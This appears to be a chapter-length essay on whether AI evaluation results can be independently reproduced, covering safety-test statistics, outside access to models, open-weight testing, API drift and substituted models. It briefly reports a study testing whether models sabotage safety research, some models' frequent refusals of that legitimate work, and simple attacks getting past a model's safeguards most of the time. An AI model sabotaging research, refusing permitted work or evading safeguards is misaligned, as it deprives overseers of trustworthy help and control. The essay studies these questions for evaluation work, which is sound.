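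Even the choice of cut-off can affect the results. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) audited its own ranking of eight models and found that several results depended on undocumented choices, including how long to wait before classing a slow model as unavailable and whether to express the tolerance in absolute or relative terms.

Finally, the rerunner has to say which claim is being tested, because a rerun can contradict a score and still support the conclusion drawn from it. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, recalculated results from AgentDojo, a test of how easily attackers can hijack an AI agent. Under one documented way of calculating the attack rate, a Gemini model had a lower rate than GPT-4o-mini (20.8% against 27.2%). Under another, GPT-4o-mini had the lower rate (19.7% against 32.0%). A Claude model had the lowest rate both times, so a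 buyer who wanted only the most resistant of the three would have chosen it either way.

### When the dangerous behaviour never appears

Safety tests often look for behaviour that should almost never happen. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed instances. The formulas above are useless for such a result, because they give a score of zero an estimated standard error of zero, as if there were no uncertainty.

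Suppose the model misbehaves with probability p in each run. The chance of n clean runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 incidents in a million uses. A tester would need 30,000 clean runs to lower the bound to one in 10,000.

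If an outsider repeats the 300 runs and also finds nothing, the combined bound falls to 0.5%. If the outsider finds one incident, the two results do not conflict, because at a true rate of one in 300, a set of 300 runs has a 37% chance of containing no incident. When the original set and the rerun have the same number of runs and the same true rate, each incident is equally likely to occur in either. The chance that five incidents would all occur in the rerun is 1 in 32, so chance becomes a poor explanation once the rerun has about five incidents and the original has none. A single confirmed incident still refutes a claim that the model *never* does something, and anyone can check it by reading the transcript.

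The 3/n rule assumes that the runs are independent and that each gives the model a real opportunity to misbehave. Three hundred runs spread over ten scenarios are weaker evidence than one run of each of 300 scenarios, because the model may behave the same way each time a scenario is repeated. Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping made the standard error on one reading test a third of its correct size. If the software is fully deterministic, repeating a scenario adds no evidence about the rate of misbehavior.

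Refusals also reduce the number of useful runs. Souly and colleagues report that two of the Claude models they tested often refused to engage with the work. If a model refused in 100 of 300 runs, only 200 would give much evidence of how it behaves when it does the job, and the bound would rise from 1% to 1.5%. If the grader also misses half of the incidents, the bound doubles.

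## Getting hold of the model

All these calculations assume that the person repeating the experiment can run the model. Anyone can repeat an ADARE experiment on Windows by buying a licence and building the virtual machine, though this is tedious. But developers of closed models sell the public only the model's outputs, and they decide which settings customers can change. Most frontier models therefore don't meet the third condition, that outsiders can obtain the thing tested. How much outsiders can still check depends on what the developer offers instead.

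### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends requests and reads the output. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave each token, and may let the evaluator fine-tune the model (train it a little further on chosen examples). With white-box access, the evaluator can read and change everything, including the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer.

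None of this requires handing over the weights. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) use "de facto white-box" for access that lets the evaluator run any process on the model but not copy it.

A doubter may also want a version of the model without safeguards. Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add separate filters that block requests or answers. Without these safeguards, an evaluator can see what the model can do, even through an ordinary request-and-answer interface. Records of how the developer trained the model help in checking other claims.

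| What the outsider gets | What the outsider can check | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The public API | How the product behaves for ordinary users, safeguards included | What the model could do without the safeguards |
| An API with more settings, token probabilities or fine-tuning | A published score at its original settings, sometimes with less random error | Most of what happens inside the model |
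| A version without safeguards | How much help a user would get after defeating the safeguards | How hard the safeguards are to defeat |
| The internals | Whether the model has abilities or hidden triggers that ordinary requests miss | What the developer trained it on |
| Training information | Whether the developer left a topic out of the training data, as it claimed | How the finished model behaves |

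Token probabilities help with the random variation between runs. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, and the API shows that it gave the right letter a probability of 80%. An evaluator without that figure would have to ask the question 100 times to estimate it with a standard error of 4 percentage points. The figure is much less useful when the model reasons at length before it answers, because the probability of the letter then depends on the reasoning that came before it in that run.

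Fine-tuning helps evaluators tell whether a model is unable or unwilling to do something. If a developer claims that its model cannot write a working attack on a web browser, a failed attempt might mean that the model lacks the skill or that its training discouraged it from trying. An evaluator who can train away the reluctance gets a better estimate of the most the model can do. Even if the model still fails after fine-tuning, that is weak evidence that its training data left out a dangerous subject, since it may have read the material and learned little from it. Checking that claim requires looking at the data, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer could let evaluators search it under supervision.

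The time available limits what an evaluator can do with any of these. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and again with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is rarely enough to build a new test or repeat a failed one. They also mention an evaluation in which OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement is useful, but to rely on it METR has to trust the company on the point an outside check is supposed to settle.

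### A Chinese model on American servers

An outsider can evaluate an open-weight model without negotiating for access. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Three weeks later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI staff had downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and run the model on CAISI's own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not see the questions, alter the model or withdraw it partway through.

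CAISI could run either the full model, which stores each weight in 16 bits, or a compressed version, which uses 8 bits and so needs half the memory but is less precise. It chose the 8-bit version because Z.ai seemed to serve that one to customers. To check that neither the compression nor a setup mistake had made the model perform worse, CAISI repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, GPQA-Diamond and the 2026 AIME mathematics exam, and reproduced both results.

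As one would hope from the forensic precedent, an outside party obtained the model, ran it and got consistent scores, with no help from the developer beyond what was already public. But CAISI depended on Z.ai's documentation. On three other mathematics tests, it used a prompt that Z.ai had published with the model, and without that prompt the scores were 5 to 10% lower.

The rerun did not settle Z.ai's broader claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay roughly between those of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI tested coding with PortBench, in which a model rewrites programs in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, while the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60% that spring. Z.ai could have reported its individual scores accurately and still overrated GLM-5.2 in the broader comparison, if the tests it chose happened to suit the model.

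The same thing had happened with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) reproduced the developer's score on GPQA-Diamond. The model appeared to be about two months behind the American frontier on the tests DeepSeek chose, but about eight months behind on CAISI's suite. CAISI had committed to the suite in advance, so it could not have picked the tests that made DeepSeek look worst. Anyone can now get both models, but because PortBench is private, nobody outside CAISI can rerun the test that most weakened Z.ai's coding claim.

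Open weights also let several groups examine a model at the same time. After Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, CAISI published an assessment of its hacking ability on 17 September. Anthropic, a direct competitor, followed with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). A month later the security firm Irregular reported that the model had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). These groups ran their own evaluations, so their results provide evidence about replicability. If any two had disagreed, a third could have examined the same weights to find out why.

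### What the weights do not include

Running such a model takes several powerful processors. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives GLM-5.3's size as 320 billion parameters (individual weights), which take up 320 gigabytes at 8 bits each. An Nvidia H200, one of the processors that CAISI used for GLM-5.2, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so an outsider needs at least three to load the model and more to run it comfortably. A university department could afford to rent them for a few days. A sceptical individual would probably have to use a company that hosts the model, and Epoch AI's trouble with empty and cut-off answers shows that this can distort a score.

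The weights also don't show how the developer made them. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, which come with their training data and code. His open-source examples, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2, do not compete with frontier models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the full account of the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A claim about what went into GLM-5.2 is therefore about as hard to check as the same claim about a closed model.

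An outsider with the weights cannot check everything about the developer's product. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without added filters, as someone running a private copy would use it, and warned that Z.ai's own API might give different results, especially on safeguards. An evaluator would have to use Z.ai's service to find out how well Z.ai protects its customers.

### How far behind the open models are

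Anyone can study a copy of an open-weight model, but the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so they don't show everything frontier AI can do. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap on 3 December 2026. It took each open model's score on an index of general ability and identified the first publicly available closed model to reach that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177. Raschka notes that closed developers may have reached those scores earlier with models they kept private, so the gap could be larger.

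The gap in hacking ability looks wider. In an October 2026 Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open-weight model at hacking, GLM-5.3, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK's AISI, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put two earlier open models four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

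How far open models appear to lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may tune their models to the public tests, or the private tests may measure skills that open models lack.

A delay of a few months is tolerable for someone checking general claims about AI. If a laboratory announces in March that models can now carry out a certain kind of attack, outsiders may be able to confirm it with a downloaded model by the autumn. Waiting does not help them check claims about a particular closed model. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index, but the two could still differ on any single test, and rerunning a test on one would not reproduce the other's score.

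### Results that the public cannot rerun

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 contains both kinds of result. CAISI used ExploitBench, a public test based on 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model gets the flawed code and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of possible milestones it reaches.

| Model | ExploitBench score | What a member of the public would need for a rerun |
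|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | The weights, which are free, and rented servers |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | A version with Anthropic's filters switched off |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | A version with OpenAI's filters switched off |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | Admission to a restricted programme, and the filters switched off |

CAISI got the three American models with their filters disabled because it wanted to measure the most they could do. A customer who ran ExploitBench on the public version of Opus 4.8 might well get a much lower score. That would not count against CAISI's figure, because the customer would have measured the model and its filters together. A score that matched CAISI's would suggest that the filters were not working.

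The results that matter most for safety tend to have this problem. To decide whether a model is dangerous, a government needs to know what someone could do with it after getting past the safeguards, and the version needed to test this is itself dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at attacking software. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. The public can test how well a released product resists misuse, but not how bad the misuse would be if the safeguards failed.

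Evaluations before release are also hard to repeat. Testers work on whatever version the developer has ready, and Charnock and colleagues point out that the model may change considerably before the public gets it. If the developer cancels the release, nobody outside will ever be able to repeat the test. GLM-5.3 was an exception. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai published two hacking scores but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. The public had to trust the scores during those two weeks, but afterwards anyone with the servers could check them.

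### Closed software in the crime laboratory

Digital forensics offers little guidance on objects that outsiders cannot obtain, but DNA analysis offers more. When several people have handled a gun, a swab of it contains a mixture of their DNA, and some of it may be too scarce or degraded to read reliably. Laboratories give the data to a program that calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data if the suspect contributed to the mixture divided by the probability if the suspect did not. A ratio of 1,000 means the data are a thousand times more probable if the suspect's DNA is in the mixture than if it is not. For years the owners of several such programs refused to show defendants the source code.

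In *People v. Hillary*, a murder case in northern New York, two of these programs gave conflicting results. Prosecutors accused Oral Nicholas Hillary of killing 12-year-old Garrett Phillips in 2011. TrueAllele, an American program, gave no statistical support for a match between Hillary and the DNA found under the boy's fingernails. STRmix, developed in New Zealand and Australia, gave a result that favoured the prosecution. In 2016 the judge excluded the STRmix evidence because the state police laboratory that produced the data had not validated the program for its own use. Hillary was acquitted a month later.

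The judge did not have to decide which program was right, and it is hard to see how he could have. In the Casey Anthony case, Craig Wilson settled a similar conflict by decoding the browser file by hand and finding one visit. A DNA mixture contains no comparable record to check. TrueAllele and STRmix rest on different statistical assumptions, so both could have worked as their designers intended and still disagreed. Two AI evaluations that use different scaffolds can likewise disagree even when both work as intended.

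In *State v. Pickett*, New Jersey prosecutors relied on TrueAllele to link Corey Pickett to evidence from a fatal shooting, and his lawyers asked for the source code. Cybergenetics, the owner, called the code a trade secret and offered an inspection on strict terms, including a $1 million liability for any breach of confidentiality. Its founder, Mark Perlin, estimated that reading all 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The trial judge refused the lawyers' request, but in February 2021 an appeal court reversed that decision and ordered disclosure of the code and related documents under a protective order, which lets the defence's experts study the material but forbids them to pass it on. The court considered the published validation studies, many of which involved the program's own developers, insufficient.

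A New York City case suggests that reading the code can be worth the trouble. In 2016 a federal judge let Nathan Adams, a defence expert in a gun case, examine the source code of the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a program developed by the city's medical examiner. Adams found a function, missing from the published description of the method, that discarded some of the DNA data under certain conditions. The judge later lifted the protective order on the code at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, which put the code online.

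Other researchers could then run it. In *The Right to Confront Your Accusers* (2019), Matthews, Adams and colleagues applied FST to 439 samples from the medical examiner's own validation study. The undisclosed function affected 104 of them, or 23.7%. It shifted results towards wrongly including people whose DNA was not in the sample. By the time of Adams's review, the city had used FST in more than 1,300 criminal cases.

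These cases support the view that secrecy and outside scrutiny can coexist. A court weighed a trade secret against the need to test a finding and ordered access under protection. In New York, that kind of access revealed an undisclosed rule in FST that had not come to light through years of use and a validation study. The comparison with AI holds well for the ordinary software around a closed model, such as filters, graders and scaffolds. An expert can read these programs, and any of them could contain a similar rule.

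The precedent applies much less well to the model itself. Adams could read the few lines of code that contained FST's rule and see what they did. An AI model's weights are billions of numbers, and no expert can tell by reading them whether the model will sabotage a task. Reviewers would have to run the model, probe its internals and train it further, so a right to inspect it would be of little use without the computers to do this.

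The legal basis for access is also narrower. Pickett got the code because the state wanted to use its output to convict him. A university researcher who doubts a published safety score has no comparable claim on the developer, although a court or regulator might have one in a case that depended on the score. A protective order also gives access to only a handful of named experts. Independent researchers could run FST and measure the damage only after a second decision, to publish its code. Publishing the weights of a model that is good at hacking might help someone commit a crime, which publishing FST did not.

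### Checking a proof without the model

Some claims about closed models can be checked without access to the model, because the output is itself the evidence. In early November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the long-open Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which means that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than a classical computer needs. The company's research system, which ran on an Anthropic model that the public cannot use, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

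Nobody needs that model to check the proof. The proof comes with a certificate for Lean, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the ones before. A sceptic can run Lean on an ordinary computer and get the same result every time, with no margin of error. The sceptic should also check that the formal statement expresses the conjecture and that the proof adds no assumptions. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists who posed the problem, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the argument and understood it.

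The Lean certificate cannot show how much of the work the AI did on its own. It would be identical if a mathematician had supplied the main idea, or if the system had failed on forty earlier runs. To judge the AI's contribution, an outsider would need the prompts, the full transcripts and a count of all the attempts, all of which would have to come from the company.

The outsider could repeat the run with access to the model, but one attempt would prove little. If the system had a one-in-ten chance of finding the proof, nine reruns out of ten would fail. A success would also be ambiguous, because the proof is now public and the system might find it online.

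Checking an output can therefore confirm that something exists, such as a proof, a repaired program or a working attack, but not how often the model produces one. It also cannot verify a claim that a model never does something dangerous, because no collection of harmless outputs can rule out a harmful one that the developer left out.

An open-weight model allows both kinds of check. In late October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A browser engineer can test each attack by running it against the unpatched version. Someone with Epoch's prompts and scaffold could also rerun GLM-5.3 to measure how often it succeeds and what it costs.

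### Why developers keep the weights

That report also shows why a developer might hesitate to publish weights. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison. But CAISI, which does not sell models, made the more basic point in its report on GLM-5.2 that anyone running a private copy can get around the safeguards, however well they resist clever prompts. The developer also cannot recall copies once the weights are published.

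Fasano and colleagues defend withholding weights against the objection that it only postpones the danger, since open models catch up within months. They accept that models comparable to Mythos Preview have now arrived, and that defenders can use them too, but argue that the delay was useful. During it, defenders in Anthropic's restricted programme found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. If even a fraction of those were fixed in time, that is a good reason not to publish the weights of the most capable models as soon as they are ready, but it is not a reason to keep out a vetted tester who works under supervision.

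The risk of theft is a more direct objection to outside testers. Weights cost a great deal to produce, and a thief could run a stolen copy without restrictions. Each person or computer given access is another to guard. Tlaie and Farrell count hostile states among the likely attackers. Even without access to the weights, an evaluator can infer secret details of a model's size and design from token probabilities.

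Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks. Evaluators could study the model's internals through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work at the developer's offices with accounts that expire. Other industries already use such controls, but technical tools such as secure enclaves still need to become faster and easier to operate before developers can rely on them at scale. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluations on the developer's premises but considered them unfeasible when they wrote in 2025. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time, which is scarce just before a release.

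Trade secrets are the weakest reason for refusing outsiders access altogether. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, agree that many details about frontier models are legitimately confidential, but point out that companies still show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their systems. The court in *Pickett* took a similar view of the TrueAllele code. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine AI developers on these terms and publish conclusions that the public can use, with sensitive parts removed.

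Under that arrangement, the public would rely on an auditor's rerun because it could not do its own. The auditor would also have to rely on the developer to some extent. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible. Until they are, an auditor who tests a model through an interface has limited means of confirming which weights are producing the answers.

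## Whether the model is still the same one

A customer using a model through an API sees its name and its answers, but not its weights. If a rerun gives a different score from the original test, the model behind the name may have changed. This problem did not arise in the comparison of 25 versions of Autopsy, because the researchers could install each version and read its number.

People who say that a model "has changed" may mean any of four things:

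- The developer has changed the model but kept its name. It may have trained the model further or replaced it with a newer one.
- The weights are the same but the host serves them differently, for example with new software, lower precision or a shorter limit on answers.
- The host has substituted another model for the one it advertises, perhaps because the other is cheaper to run.
- The developer has withdrawn the model, so outsiders can no longer run it at all.

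API drift occurs when the behavior of a model behind an API changes over time but the model's name stays the same. Further training, new serving software, or the substitution of a different model can cause it. Forensic software changes in similar ways, but an examiner can usually work around the changes.

| What happened | Equivalent in forensics | What an examiner can do | What an API customer can do |
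|---|---|---|---|
| Changed model, same name | Autopsy updates itself but shows the old version number | Install a saved copy of the old version | Ask for a dated version, if there is one |
| Same model, served differently | The same Autopsy runs with another time-zone setting | Rebuild the original setup in a virtual machine | Ask the host for its settings |
| Substituted model | A download labelled "Autopsy" contains another program | Compare the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, with the official one | Compare the answers statistically |
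| Withdrawn model | The developers take an old release off their website | Use a copy that somebody kept | Nothing, unless the developer brings the model back |

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model is in as good a position as the examiner. The fourth premise is in doubt for people who depend on an API, as almost everyone must with a closed model.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known study of API drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's API offered March and June snapshots (dated versions) of each model, so the researchers could give both versions the same questions, much as one can run two versions of Autopsy on the same disk. GPT-4's results changed a great deal in those three months.

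| What GPT-4 did | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Said correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Wrote code that passed its tests exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Wrote code that passed once the researchers removed any other text | 52% | 70% |
| Found the right answer on Wikipedia, using a fixed scaffold | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Answered questions from opinion polls | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answered sensitive questions when the prompt tried to trick it into doing so | 78% | 31% |
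| Answered US medical exam questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The two results for code come from the same answers. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code that would make it display neatly in a chat window but stopped it from running. GPT-4's score for searching Wikipedia was so low in March partly because its replies were not in the form the scaffold expected. The score on the medical exam changed only slightly, but 12.2% of the individual answers were different in June.

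Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, disagreed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers, so the right answer was always "prime". Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, and the March version nearly always answered "prime" while the June version nearly always answered "composite". In their view, neither version could do the task, and only the guess had changed.

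Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and the 84.0% comes from this larger set. A model that always answered "prime" would have scored only 50% on it, but the objection may still hold, because the added composites were easier to spot than Narayanan and Kapoor's. Narayanan and Kapoor had chosen composites with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues had picked theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which are even or end in 5. A model that recognised only these, from the last digit, and called everything else prime would score about 84%. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked that way in March, but it fits an error that Chen and colleagues reprinted, in which GPT-4 decided that 4323 is not divisible by 3.

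Narayanan and Kapoor's broader point was that a change in behaviour is different from a loss of ability. Developers regularly fine-tune their models, which can bring out an ability or suppress it without removing it. In slides for a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) added that a slightly different prompt might restore the old performance. The results for code support them, because the June version wrote better programs but scored worse. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were improving or declining.

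None of this helps someone who wants to reproduce a published score. A package with fixed prompts and a fixed grader would have given 52% in March and 10% in June, regardless of how well GPT-4 could program. But a rerunner who got 10% would be wrong to conclude that GPT-4 could no longer program, and it would be just as wrong to conclude that a model has lost a dangerous ability because it has stopped answering the old prompts.

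The dispute is a good example of an outside check. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced one of the study's findings, that the June version ignored an instruction to think step by step, and thanked the researchers for making the experiments so easy to repeat. They could reproduce the finding because OpenAI still offered both snapshots.

Other measurements from 2023 suggest that the changes came in jumps. *ChatLog* (2023) tested ChatGPT every month and found notable shifts from March to April and from June to July. ChatGPT's score on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. One would expect this pattern if OpenAI had released new versions, and it means that two tests a week apart can differ more than two a month apart.

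### Two disputed scores

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI released o3 to the public the following April. Epoch AI, which had created the test, ran it on the released model and found that the model solved about 10% of the problems. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, dates Epoch's results to 18 April.

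The released model was a different version from the one OpenAI had tested. *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, from Candid.Technology, reports that OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had made it cheaper to run and more useful in general. It probably also used less computing on each problem, since OpenAI had said in December that its own score came from aggressive settings. The scaffold may have differed too. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post, notes that nobody outside OpenAI knew what extra help o3 had, and suggests that it could run Python code.

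The problem sets also differed, but that cannot explain the whole gap. OpenAI probably used the 180 problems that existed in November 2024, while Epoch used a later set of 290. If the larger set included the smaller one, a model that solved a quarter of the first 180 (45 problems) would score at least 15.5% on all 290, even if it failed every new problem.

A second test of o3, ARC-AGI-1, makes it easier to separate the causes because its questions stayed the same. The test is a set of visual puzzles from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives the December scores, and its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives the released model's scores.

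| Version of o3 | Computing per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 172 times the lower amount | 87.5% |
| Preview, December 2024 | Lower amount | 75.7% |
| Released, April 2025 | Medium setting | 53% |
| Released, April 2025 | Low setting | 41% |

The preview gained about 12 points when given 172 times as much computing. The released model at its medium setting scored about 23 points below the preview's lower-compute result. ARC Prize counted seven puzzles that returned no result as failures, but even if o3 had solved all seven, it would have reached only 60%. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, had less computing available, and was tuned for chat. The preview had also trained on much of the public part of ARC-AGI-1, while the released model had not trained on it directly.

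Nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much of the 23 points came from the model and how much from the computing. That would require running the preview at the released model's settings, and the preview never went on sale. The December scores may well have been accurate, and ARC Prize had verified the score on its own benchmark, but customers could not reproduce them with anything sold as o3.

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, the head of a small AI company, released Reflection 70B, a model that anyone could download, and presented it as the best open-weight model in the world. It was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further trained to notice and correct its own mistakes. Artificial Analysis tested the published weights and found that they did worse on MMLU than Meta's original. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave testers a private API, which did better but still fell short of the claims.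 Some users then reported signs that the API was passing their requests to Anthropic's Claude. Sahil Chaudhary, who had worked on the model with Shumer, denied this. A month later he published a new account with lower scores on some tests, and attributed the drop partly to a bug in the original test code.

Testers settled one question within days because everyone who downloaded the weights was testing the same file. The private API added uncertainty. Testers saw only the text it returned, so a good score could have come from Reflection, Claude or a mixture of the two.

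### Same weights, different answers

When users complained in April 2024 that Claude 3 had gotten worse, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that this could not have happened. In a comment reprinted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2024), he wrote that the model was stored in a file that never changed, and that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded that file and ran exactly the same software.

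Anthropic found three such places the next year. In August and early September 2025, three separate bugs made Claude's answers worse while the weights stayed the same. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's account:

- A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on 31 August.
- A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the output of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and of Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September.
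- A fault in a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a processor, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), later added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second bug. Part of the difficulty was that Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of processor, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and the symptoms differed between them. Two testers could have sent the same question in the same minute and received answers of different quality.

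Suppose a model that normally scores 77% is rerun entirely in that worst hour. If, among the affected 16%, half of the answers it would normally get right come out wrong, the score falls to about 71%. A tester who allowed only for random variation between runs would conclude that the original number was false. Asking the developer might not have helped, since The Decoder reported that its internal checks missed the problems at first and that it identified them only after many users had complained.

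In spring 2026 a similar series of complaints had its cause in the scaffold. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the API was unaffected, but three changes had made its coding product worse:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. It fixed this on 10 April.
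- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, along with a limit on text between steps. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. At first, neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations exposed the drop. A score from a test with Claude Code that spring may therefore depend on the week of the test. A tester who recorded the Claude Code version and reasoning setting has a good chance of recreating the conditions.

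Open-weight models have the same problem when an outsider pays a company to host them. Epoch AI ran several on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, four times each, and found differences between hosts for every model. It considers the choice of host the largest source of variation in evaluation results. Some hosts returned empty answers or timed out, and some cut answers off at a lower limit than they advertised. When requests came through OpenRouter, a website that passes requests on to many hosts, Amazon's service did not receive the setting for reasoning effort, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

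Hosts also made more mistakes with a new model, GLM-4.6, than with the established Qwen3. This is awkward for outside testers, because people most want independent results in the first days after a release. The developer's own API is the natural reference, but Epoch notes that it often has weaker data security guarantees, so testers may not want to send it private questions.

### Paying for one model and getting another

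Some sellers appear to replace the advertised model with a different one. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell access in certain countries, including China, and many researchers there use unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call these services shadow APIs and report finding 17 of them in the code of 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

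The team then tested three resellers, chosen partly for their popularity. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash correctly answered 83.82% of the questions in MedQA, a medical test, through Google's own API, but only about 37% through any of the resellers. Of 24 endpoints (separate connections to a named model), 11 failed a test designed to identify a model from its answers to carefully chosen questions. These identifications are only probable, so a failure is evidence that another model was substituted, but not proof. The results also provide little evidence about official hosts, since they come from only three resellers.

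Results from these services are nearly impossible to check. An outsider who reruns an experiment from one of the 187 papers with the official model may get a different score because the original researchers had unknowingly tested something else. The outsider may also be unable to use the same reseller, since four of the 17 had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote.

### Comparing an API with a reference copy

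A customer who suspects that an API is not serving the advertised model can compare its answers with those of a copy known to be genuine. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. It works as follows:

1. Choose 20 to 25 prompts, such as the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article for the model to continue.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from the reference copy and ten from the API, with the same settings.
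3. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same character.
4. Take the average count for pairs from the reference copy (R), pairs from the API (A), and mixed pairs with one answer from each (M). Apart from a scaling factor, the distance between the two sources is R + A − 2M.
5. Shuffle all the answers, deal them into two piles at random, and calculate the distance between the piles. Repeat this many times. If the real distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the two sources are probably different.

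Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average. If pairs with one answer from each source also average 12 matches, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they average only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6, and the shuffling shows whether a distance of 6 could easily arise by chance. The test needs no answer key, so it also works for tasks that can't be graded automatically.

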